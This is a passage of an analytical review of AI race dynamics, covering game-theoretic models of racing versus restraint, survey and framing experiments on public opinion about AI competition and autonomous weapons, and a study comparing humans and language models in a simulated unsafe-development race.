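More teams usually mean more danger, so talk that drew new builders into the field could do harm even if it made nobody more hostile. More teams can lower the risk when µ is large, meaning that skill matters much more than cutting corners. If µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is about 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

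In every case the model covers, the race is safest when no team knows its position. Two teams that know they are level will cut their safety almost to nothing, but if neither knows, each must consider that the gap may be too wide for a small cut to change who wins. A company that boasts about its progress could therefore increase the danger without saying anything hostile. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy could also destroy the trust teams need to reach an agreement, an effect their model doesn't include.

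No player in this model can decide to stop, and disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Later models relax one or both of these assumptions, and the answer depends on which of two games the players are in.

### Two games that look alike

People who think a race is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates it with the payoffs below, which are for one country. The other country faces the same choice.

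| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

Both countries would be better off if both held back, which gives them 3 each, than if both raced, which gives them 2 each. But racing gives a country 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 2 + 2p. Racing is worth more for every possible p, so a country will race even if it completely trusts its rival to hold back.

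The paper ends with different payoffs, which make the game a trust dilemma (also known as a stag hunt):

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 5 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

Holding back is now worth 5p and racing is worth 1 + 2p, where p is the chance that the rival holds back, so holding back is the better choice when p is above one third. If a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 2.0 and racing 1.8, so it holds back. If a belligerent speech by the rival's leader lowers that estimate to 30 per cent, holding back is worth 1.5 and racing 1.6, so it races. If the rival loses confidence in the same way, both race and get 1 each, instead of the 5 each they would have got by holding back. This self-fulfilling prophecy requires no change in the technology, and it doesn't need the conditions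 about sharing research that Yudkowsky thought such prophecies needed. In the prisoner's dilemma the same speech would make no difference, because both governments would already be racing.

Reassuring a rival is harder than alarming it. In the trust dilemma, a country that secretly intends to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 if the rival races too. It would therefore promise restraint just as an honest country would, so a sensible rival will discount the promise. Belligerent talk is easier to believe, since a country hoping for cooperation has little reason to threaten. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a related problem, in which a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage wants to show that it won't use it to violate another state's sovereignty. If it fails, the other state may attack first. The paper adapts older models of how a defender proves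 that it is willing to fight, and considers signals that require a sacrifice, such as spending money in advance or ensuring that the state would lose something by breaking a promise later.

Talk could matter even in a prisoner's dilemma if it changed what a country wanted or feared, because that would change the payoffs. So people who disagree about which game the world is in are partly disagreeing about what governments believe.

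### The case against the prisoner's dilemma

The 2026 LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes two writers who think competitors can't escape the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any treaty would be unstable because one side could too easily break out and reach superintelligence first. Hunter Ash contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without firing. In the view of people who fear AI, building AGI is the same as firing it, so a country that lost the race could not retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

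In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as such arguments do, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. They argue that if this is true, racing is too dangerous to be worth it. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack its rival's data centres before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat any army would threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it, and progress fast enough to leave every rival behind would allow little time to develop controls. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overthrow their own country's democracy. Every government should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only for fear that someone else was about to.

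They also think that American advocates of racing have given China and Russia good reason to worry. They cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. A rival might leave such a project alone if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, if the project stayed secret, or if it expected to win the race. Public calls for dominance remove the first possibility, although the case for racing assumes that the rival already understands.

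In the sample payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in nine. (Read in the usual order, the printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, but then holding back would always be best and the game would not be a trust dilemma.)

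Another example in the same paper gives a very different threshold. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, an outcome it considers no better than extinction. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. This calculation leaves out the risks of war and of tyranny at home, so anyone who thinks those risks are small should find the paper's conclusion much less convincing.

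Katzke and Futerman say a public promise does little to establish trust, and no realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They put more hope in inspection. The largest data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors may learn military secrets, which is one reason arms control is rare, but a country could keep its military computing away from the inspected sites. They think inspections wouldn't have to be perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. They concede inspection would be harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many sites or with far less hardware.

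*Against racing to AGI* gets from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma in three steps. The first lowers the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because racing increases several independent dangers, such as misuse and preventive war, and technical work on AI's goals would remove only one of them. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The second lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate rivals, and they could steal the AI or sabotage the project. If the rival is certain to hold back, racing is now only as good as restraint, but it is still better if there is any doubt.

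Only the last step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, produces a trust dilemma. The justification for the higher payoff is that cooperation would make AI safer and could reduce the risk of war. That may be true, but a reader who accepts all the paper's claims about the dangers of racing yet expects little from cooperation would still have no reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the threshold of one third isn't an estimate of how much trust real governments need.

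They are more confident that one country's racing changes its opponent's beliefs about the game. In 2025, they didn't think a true race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. If they were right, a government could have started the race by treating it as inevitable.

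*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also arrives at a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's payoff is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. Precautions slow a country down, so each country cuts them to the minimum. ψ resembles enmity, but it doesn't drive the result. Cutting precautions doesn't make a country's rival less capable, so the country would race even if ψ were zero. It races because the formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophe. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that defeat is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a more distant one, and some officials may well see it that way.

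### Slowing down is different from stopping

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reduces the disagreement to one inequality. Two countries each develop AGI at either a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one gets there first. The first country gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of getting there first.

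A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a trust dilemma, and the payoffs imply that a country should hold back when it thinks its rival will hold back with a probability above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

For example, let A be 10, x be 0.25 and c be 4. If a government thinks coming second would be worth 6, it needs to be 25 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. If it comes to believe that the winner will share little and coming second is worth just 2, it needs to be 50 per cent confident. A government that is 40 per cent confident would hold back in the first case and race in the second, although its opinion of what the rival will do has not changed. If it also decided that the danger was exaggerated and lowered c to 1.5,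 it would race even if it were certain that the rival would hold back.

In a longer version of the game, AGI may not arrive for many rounds, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. The nearer AGI seems, the more its prize and its danger matter compared with those returns. Predictions that AGI is close therefore make restraint harder if the final contest is a prisoner's dilemma, but easier if it is a trust dilemma.

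*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches a surprising conclusion about hostility by assuming that nobody gets AI if both sides pause. If one side builds alone, it either wins or loses control and dooms everyone. Building alone is a bad bet if the chance of doom is above 1/(1 + k), where k is how many times worse doom is than winning is good. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only if k is 1. If k is 9, a 10 per cent chance of doom is enough to make the game a trust dilemma, and if k is 99, 1 per cent is enough. One commenter noted that leaders who hope AI will save them from ageing might put a very high value on winning.

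This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, so fear of the rival can never turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear does raise how much each side must trust the other before it will hold back. With a 20 per cent chance of doom and k at 9, a side needs to be about 44 per cent confident that its rival will hold back if losing is as bad as winning is good, and about 62 per cent confident if losing is three times as bad.

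The post and the RAND report disagree because they mean different things by restraint. In the RAND model, one of two cautious countries still wins the race, so each is tempted to improve its chances, and the temptation grows with its fear of losing. If both countries stop completely, there is no race to lose. This is a reason to think that a treaty to halt development would survive more hostility than an agreement to develop AI carefully, but only if each side could tell that the other had stopped.

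### When a pause serves both sides

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each country's own interests. In the model, a safe win is worth 1 to a country and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W reflects hostility and how quickly a lead turns into military power. Everyone loses C if control is lost, and C can be much greater than 1. A country that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, and one that pauses accepts none.

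The model also includes uncertainty, σ. Roussel and colleagues describe this as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so it works as doubt about who will win. For two equally capable countries, the formulas give these thresholds:

| W | σ | A pause pays if the rival also pauses | A pause pays whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
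| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

If C is below the lower threshold, both countries race. Between the two thresholds they are in a trust dilemma, and above the higher one both pause without needing to trust each other. For example, if they put C at 1.2 and σ is 0.1, they can agree to pause when W is 0.7 but will race when W is 1. Greater fear of each other's victory can therefore rule out an agreement, even though both still think losing control would be worse than winning would be good.

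When countries are unequal, the leader can also pause while the follower races. With a lead of 0.2, W at 1, σ at 0.1 and C at 2, the leader will pause whatever the follower does. The follower will race, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up, and would pause only if C were above about 3.6. Trust doesn't help, since the follower would race even if it were sure the leader would pause. But if the follower's W fell to 0.5, its threshold would fall to about 1.3 and it would pause too. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety depends on how much the follower fears the leader's victory.

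The case for a moratorium depends heavily on payoffs in which a pause removes all the risk and one of the pausing countries still wins superintelligence safely. This makes the moratorium more like a perfectly careful race than a ban. The 15 per cent figure is also weak. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes, but those surveys didn't cover how much of the danger a pause would remove.

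The conclusion reverses if a pause removes none of the risk. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), waiting doesn't make AI any safer, so players race however large the possible catastrophe is. A player faces the same catastrophe whether it or a rival goes first, but going first offers a chance of the prize. Warnings about doom would have no effect on these players unless they also came to believe that they could use the extra time to make AI safer. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of AGI to more countries.

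Roussel and colleagues recognise that governments act on the danger they perceive. They think this perception is growing, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. None of these shows how a head of government would weigh losing control of AI against losing to China. Roussel and colleagues also treat C as a fixed fact in their model and leave differing beliefs to future work. The RAND report assumes that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way.

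In every example here where talk changes the outcome, the change in enmity, trust or the fear of losing is an assumption. If race talk does change those beliefs, the effect in these models could be large when governments are close to a threshold, but it would be zero if they were far from one or already assumed the worst of each other.

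## How wording changes public opinion on AI competition

Survey researchers can partly test whether talk changes people's attitudes to a rival by giving randomly chosen groups different texts and comparing their answers. Because the groups are random, a large difference probably comes from the texts.

### Three articles about an arms race

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report an early experiment of this kind on 2,000 American adults. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in June 2018 and matched and weighted the sample to resemble the adult population. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis beforehand, so they couldn't try many methods and report whichever gave a striking result.

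All participants read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A quarter of them read only this, while the rest also read one of three short articles.

The "stay ahead" article reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI, particularly for military use, to keep ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a White House security official, who compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project. The "risk of war" article described the danger that both countries would rush out military systems they couldn't control, leading to accidents that might involve nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the "most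 likely cause of World War Three". The "common humanity" article described the danger in the same way but ended with Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and hoped that researchers would create it "for the good of the world".

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages.

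The table shows the share who agreed and the change in the average score compared with people who read no article. The changes come from the published answers, counting each "don't know" as the overall average, as Zhang and Dafoe did.

| Article | Agree: invest more | Change in score | Agree: cooperate | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | | 48.5% | |
| Stay ahead | 47.8% | −0.08 | 45.9% | −0.09 |
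| Risk of war | 46.1% | −0.17 | 50.3% | +0.05 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | −0.01 | 51.2% | +0.04 |

Only the fall of 0.17 was statistically significant. The average score fell from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale four points long. The share of respondents who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 per cent. Zhang and Dafoe describe the fall in the average score as a 27 per cent decrease in agreement, which could be misread to mean that a quarter of the respondents changed their minds.

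Even that result is fairly weak. With about 500 people in each group, luck alone would produce a difference this large perhaps one time in fifty. The experiment made six such comparisons, so there was roughly a one in ten chance that at least one difference would be this large by chance. Oddly, the "common humanity" article contained the same warning about accidents and nuclear weapons but had almost no effect on support for investment. Perhaps the words "World War Three" made the difference, or perhaps people reacted to Musk and Hawking themselves.

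The "stay ahead" article lowered support for military investment. Support for cooperation also fell slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. Critics of race talk would expect such an article to raise support for investment and lower support for cooperation, so this is some evidence against the idea that one nationalist article can easily stir up the public.

However, the experiment didn't test race framing as a whole, because every respondent had already read that an arms race was beginning. It compared people who had read only that with people who had then read an argument for winning the race. To measure the effect of the framing, it would have needed a group who read about American and Chinese investment in AI without any mention of a race. The two statements also spelled out the downsides of each policy, which real speeches in favour of racing usually leave out.

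Many respondents saw no conflict between cooperation and more military AI. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05, so support for one policy barely predicted support for the other. According to *Appendix C* of the study, the correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.12, among those who read about the risk of war. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain why the two policies conflict, and suggested testing longer opinion articles or videos.

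Another experiment in the same survey varied only the term in a question about whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. About 82 per cent of respondents agreed overall, and the choice of term made no detectable difference.

### When another country builds first

Opinion shifts much more when a question asks people to suppose that other countries are building AI weapons. Between 25 April and 5 May 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that studies technology and national security. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other nations developed the weapons first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per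 cent. Strong support roughly doubled, to 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. An earlier survey of internet users by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found a similar rise in support, from 30 to 45 per cent.

Gallup compared answers to two questions and did not report randomly dividing its sample. People who hear "what if other countries do it first?" right after giving an opinion may guess that they are supposed to reconsider. They may also stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the measured shift too small. Giving each version to a separate random group would avoid both problems.

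Even randomly dividing respondents between the two questions still wouldn't test wording, because the second question describes a different situation. Someone who wants AI weapons only if other countries have them can answer no to the first and yes to the second without changing their view. This is how someone in a trust dilemma should think. But it means that exaggerated reports of a rival's programme could win support for weapons the public would otherwise reject, and that credible evidence of restraint could reduce that support. The Axios headline named China, but the question, as Vigers and Lall describe it, was about other nations in general.

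A newer randomised experiment supports the basic pattern. *AI on the Battlefield?*, based on 2,500 Americans, found that people became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons after learning that rivals or allies were already developing them. Fear of attack can't fully explain this, since news about allies also raised support. Respondents may have taken an ally's programme as a sign that such weapons were useful or acceptable. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had described similar findings in a lecture that The Colgate Maroon-News covered in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. People's objections also weakened when they heard that the weapons would protect American forces.

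The type of enemy may matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a preregistered experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and two colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets affected support for autonomous weapons in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

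Differently worded questions can also seem to reveal a change of opinion when there isn't one. In a poll by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 21 per cent of Americans wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, and another 49 per cent wanted research without deployment. When asked another question, 71 per cent agreed that the country should research and develop these weapons to understand the technology and defend itself, even if it chose not to deploy them. That is about the same as the 70 per cent who had supported at least research in the first question, but someone who compared only the 21 and 71 per cent figures could easily conclude that mentioning enemies had raised support by 50 points.

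### Safety or the lead over China

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) asked 2,702 voters in April 2026 to weigh safety against competition, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Two months later, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 per cent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI, while 22 per cent thought it not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it important, by 54 to 34 per cent.

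By contrast, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. These results can be reconciled, since people can want their country to lead and still choose safety when they can't have both. Asking people how important leadership is doesn't show what they would give up for it.

The alternatives a poll offers can matter more than its tone. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group sympathetic to regulation, asked 1,007 likely American voters about federal oversight of AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent, so a majority supported it under every wording. But the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also shows that support for a specific policy can be unstable. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose a temporary ban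 on AI more powerful than today's, but only 21 per cent chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

That difference of 42 percentage points is far larger than any effect in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment. It is relevant to the complaint that talk of a race makes people forget solutions in which no single project wins. If a speaker asks only whether our side or the other side should build superintelligence, many listeners may pick ours even though they would have preferred something else. The poll didn't ask people to choose between sides, but it shows how much support can depend on whether an alternative is offered.

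The same may be true of international cooperation. The institute found that 55 per cent supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26 per cent opposed it. Gallup also found majorities in favour of developing AI with other countries. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries in which people chose between policies whose features varied at random. Respondents preferred safety to innovation, yet those in the United States and China didn't favour international rules over national ones. Support for regulation in general was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so people in the two countries supposedly racing are among the most supportive of restraint, though they may just want their own governments to impose it.

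### Imagining a crisis

Frightening people might help cooperation if it shows them where an AI race could lead. A small experiment on this recruited 42 people from a chat channel for LessWrong readers. About half first imagined being the American president in a scenario where China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. China was hiding its plans and would soon hand its military over to the AI, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. The choice was similar to one James Miller had given a fictional president. Of those who read the scenario, 38 per cent ordered the attack.

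Both groups then estimated how likely four kinds of American-Chinese cooperation were in the next hundred years:

| Form of cooperation | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI for new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| Robust pause in AI development by both countries | 13% | 19% |
| Most research moved to a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

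All four estimates were higher among those who read the scenario, and a combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, just below the usual threshold for significance. But with about 21 people in each group, one person who answers 90 per cent instead of 10 raises the group's average by nearly four points. Two unusually hopeful people could produce most of the difference in any row. The four rows also aren't independent evidence, because someone who is optimistic about inspections will probably be optimistic about a pause.

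The result is a reason to run a larger study, but it is weak evidence of how the general public would react. A higher estimate also doesn't mean that someone has become more cooperative. A reader might still order the strike even if they think a treaty is more likely because the scenario made a near-disaster easier to imagine.

A later experiment gave a similar scenario to 40 people in the United States and found no significant change in their attitudes to cooperation. Ninety per cent of the conservatives who faced the decision authorised the strike, compared with 20 per cent of the liberals, but the two groups' views on cooperation did not differ significantly. In a companion experiment, 39 people considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligence, and most concluded that they would trust nobody. This didn't significantly change their support for cooperation. But across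 the two studies, average agreement that a joint international project would be better than a competitive race was already between 5.6 and 6.1 out of 7, which left little room for it to rise. Samples this small could also easily miss a moderate effect.

### From opinions to decisions

These studies record what people say shortly after reading a few sentences, when their answers have no consequences for them. The effects might fade within days, or they might build up over years of similar news. People also bring older views with them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that the best predictor of support for military AI was how much benefit people saw in AI generally, a view that one article is unlikely to change much.

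Public opinion can still affect policy indirectly. *Beyond Killer Robots* describes how governments can be left free to develop military AI if the public doesn't object, while campaigners can use public concern to restrict it. The Gallup result therefore gives anyone who wants AI weapons a political reason to emphasise what other countries are building.

Heads of AI laboratories and national security officials know more than survey respondents, have heard the arguments many times, and may have a career or a company that depends on the answer. This could make them harder to sway with a change of wording. It could also make them more sensitive to signs of a rival's intentions, which most of the public has little reason to follow.

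The main criticism of race talk also concerns its effect on the rival country, but Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were Americans reading about what America should do. To test whether such talk provokes a rival, researchers would need to show American statements to people in China and ask what they now expected the United States to do and how their own government should respond. Even then, the respondents would be members of the public, because the officials whose reactions matter most rarely take part in survey experiments.

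## How people behave in experimental races and role-play games

In economic experiments, unlike in surveys about what a country should do, people make choices that affect their own earnings and someone else's. Researchers can change how they describe a choice without changing the payoffs.

### One game, two names

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had pairs of people play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. They called it the "Wall Street Game" for some pairs and the "Community Game" for others, but kept the rules and payoffs the same. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, according to a table in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). In an earlier version by Samuels and Ross, players in the Community Game cooperated more than twice as much as those in the Wall Street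 Game. Liberman, Samuels and Ross also asked people who knew the players to predict who would cooperate. These acquaintances couldn't tell the cooperators from the defectors, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

The 34.6-point difference comes from only 48 people, and small studies that find a large effect usually exaggerate it. Later prisoner's dilemma experiments with more players found smaller differences. In *Social framing effects* (2012), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues compared a Community Game with a Stock Market Game among 448 players and found a gap of 18.5 points. *Playing a different game*, by Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, used similar names with 204 people and found a gap of 10.7 points. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen compared "Community" with "Banker" among 52 people and found an 8.9-point difference in the opposite direction.

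Names have had even less effect in public goods games, where several players decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. Five experiments, one with 528 participants, found no statistically significant effect in groups of three or more people who each played once. So a name can probably change how two strangers treat each other, but by much less than the original experiment suggested, and perhaps hardly at all in a larger group.

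Most of the successful experiments compared a friendly name with a competitive one, so they can't show which of the two made the difference. This matters here because critics of race talk say that competitive language does harm, which is a different claim from saying that friendly language does good. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports a new experiment that included a neutral version. The researchers had 188 people in Zurich play public goods games called the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or simply the "Game". In a single round, the name made no detectable difference to how much people contributed. Over ten rounds with changing partners, average contributions out of 20 points were:

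| Name | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| Community Game | 11.2 |
| Environment Game | 9.6 |
| Game | 8.3 |
| Wall Street Game | 7.4 |

The Community name raised contributions by nearly three points compared with the neutral name. The Wall Street name lowered them by less than one point, which could easily be chance. Perhaps people already treat a neutrally named game about money as competitive, so a competitive name changes their behavior little. These results are somewhat uncertain because the researchers ran only two sessions under each name, and players influenced one another within a session. One unusually generous group could account for much of the difference.

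### Wanting to cooperate and expecting cooperation

Giving a game a friendly name might make players want to cooperate, or it might make them expect others to. Ellingsen and colleagues separated these explanations by changing who could choose and when. The name affected cooperation when both players chose at once, but not when only one player controlled her own action, or when they moved in turn and the second already knew what the first had done. If the word "community" simply made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in those versions too. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name affects what players expect of each other.

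This is close to what Hanson thought talk of total war would do. It also helps explain why a name can matter in a prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting always pays more money. Many people are willing to give up some money to cooperate with a cooperator but don't want a defector to exploit them, so for them the game is a trust dilemma.

*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports an experiment that supports the explanation, though the effect was the opposite of the usual one. Players took turns contributing to a shared project, and they gave significantly more when it was called the Wall Street Game. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players expected of each other and what they thought others expected of them. Expectations still seem to explain the difference, but the competitive-sounding name had somehow raised them, so an audience may not hear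 a word as its author intended.

Columbus and colleagues propose more specifically that a game's name affects what players do by changing how much they think their interests conflict. A speech that describes AI as a contest with one winner directly asserts such a conflict. But the strangers in these experiments had little information besides the name. American and Chinese officials have decades of experience with each other, so one more speech should change their expectations less than a name changes a stranger's. A speech can also reveal the speaker's intentions, whereas players know that the experimenter chose the name. These results therefore don't establish how much a leader's words would alarm a rival.

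If players rely on wording mainly because they lack other information, it should affect them less when they can see what the other player has already done. That adds to the case for inspections, which would give each side more information than polite language does.

### Racing against a rival you can see

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as the heads of two companies racing for "technological supremacy". Players could watch each other. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

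In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice, then saw the result. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But the winner, unlike the loser, might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version.

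Under these rules, players have a strong incentive to choose unsafe development occasionally. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose safety tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that player has about a 7 per cent chance of a setback and can expect about 103 points. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the player can still expect about 99 points. If both players always choose unsafe development, they also tie, but each can expect only about 27 points at a maximum risk of 60 per cent.

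Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the results supported neither. They expected people to behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but after the opening round, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time in both versions. They also tested whether people who preferred riskier gambles in an earlier task would take more risks in the race, and found no significant relationship.

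People in the 10 per cent version, which was added later, chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other versions is statistically significant, but the three versions ran at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. The analysis found no clear sign that nationality affected behaviour, but the comparison is still weaker evidence than random assignment would have given.

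After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and this exploratory analysis produced the more interesting results. The clearest is that players tended to follow a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. In a model that considers each influence separately, the coefficient for this effect is 0.863, so a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4. If a player had a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe development after a rival's safe move, the chance after an unsafe move would be about 70 per cent.

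The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is much weaker. In the most detailed model, if both players chose safety in the previous round, a player one step behind has odds of an unsafe choice about a third higher than a player who is level (coefficient −0.296 per step ahead, p = 0.048). That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 57 per cent. The p-value is just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and it rises to 0.113 if the model leaves out the player's opening move. For players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimate reverses, and being ahead goes with slightly more risk. Averaged over these situations, position has no significant effect.

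Another analysis, which follows the registered plan more closely, allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. In that analysis, neither the rival's last move (p = 0.057) nor the player's position (p = 0.064) is quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from both players in some pairs being reckless, rather than from one reacting to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against interpreting the results causally, since each choice depends on everything both players have done before. It is still plausible that players copy a rival's risky moves, which would fit the long record of tit-for-tat play in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

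These results don't show that talking about a race makes people reckless, because everyone read the same instructions about a technological race, a competitor and supremacy, and only the maximum risk changed. Players also couldn't send each other messages, so they could respond only to what a rival did. To test the effect of the wording, Fernández Domingos and Han would have had to keep the payoffs the same but describe the game differently to some pairs, for example as two companies developing a medicine.

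The results suggest that if people copy each other's risks, a description that makes a few players reckless at the start could also make rivals who never heard it reckless. But a rival who watches closely may also notice restraint and realize that a fear of recklessness was mistaken. In this experiment, a setback hurt only the winner. A player might respond quite differently if they expected a rival's recklessness to kill them both.

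### Language models in the same race

A month later, Fernández Domingos and Han joined a larger group that ran the same race with AI language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares 420 records of play by seven models with those of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent.

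OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but it made its choices differently. The best single predictor of a person's next choice was the rival's last move, which carried 48 per cent of the weight in a statistical model of people's choices, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only AI model that resembled people in this respect. Claude Opus 5 responded mostly to the stated risk. It chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, whereas people behaved much the same at 60 and 90 per cent.

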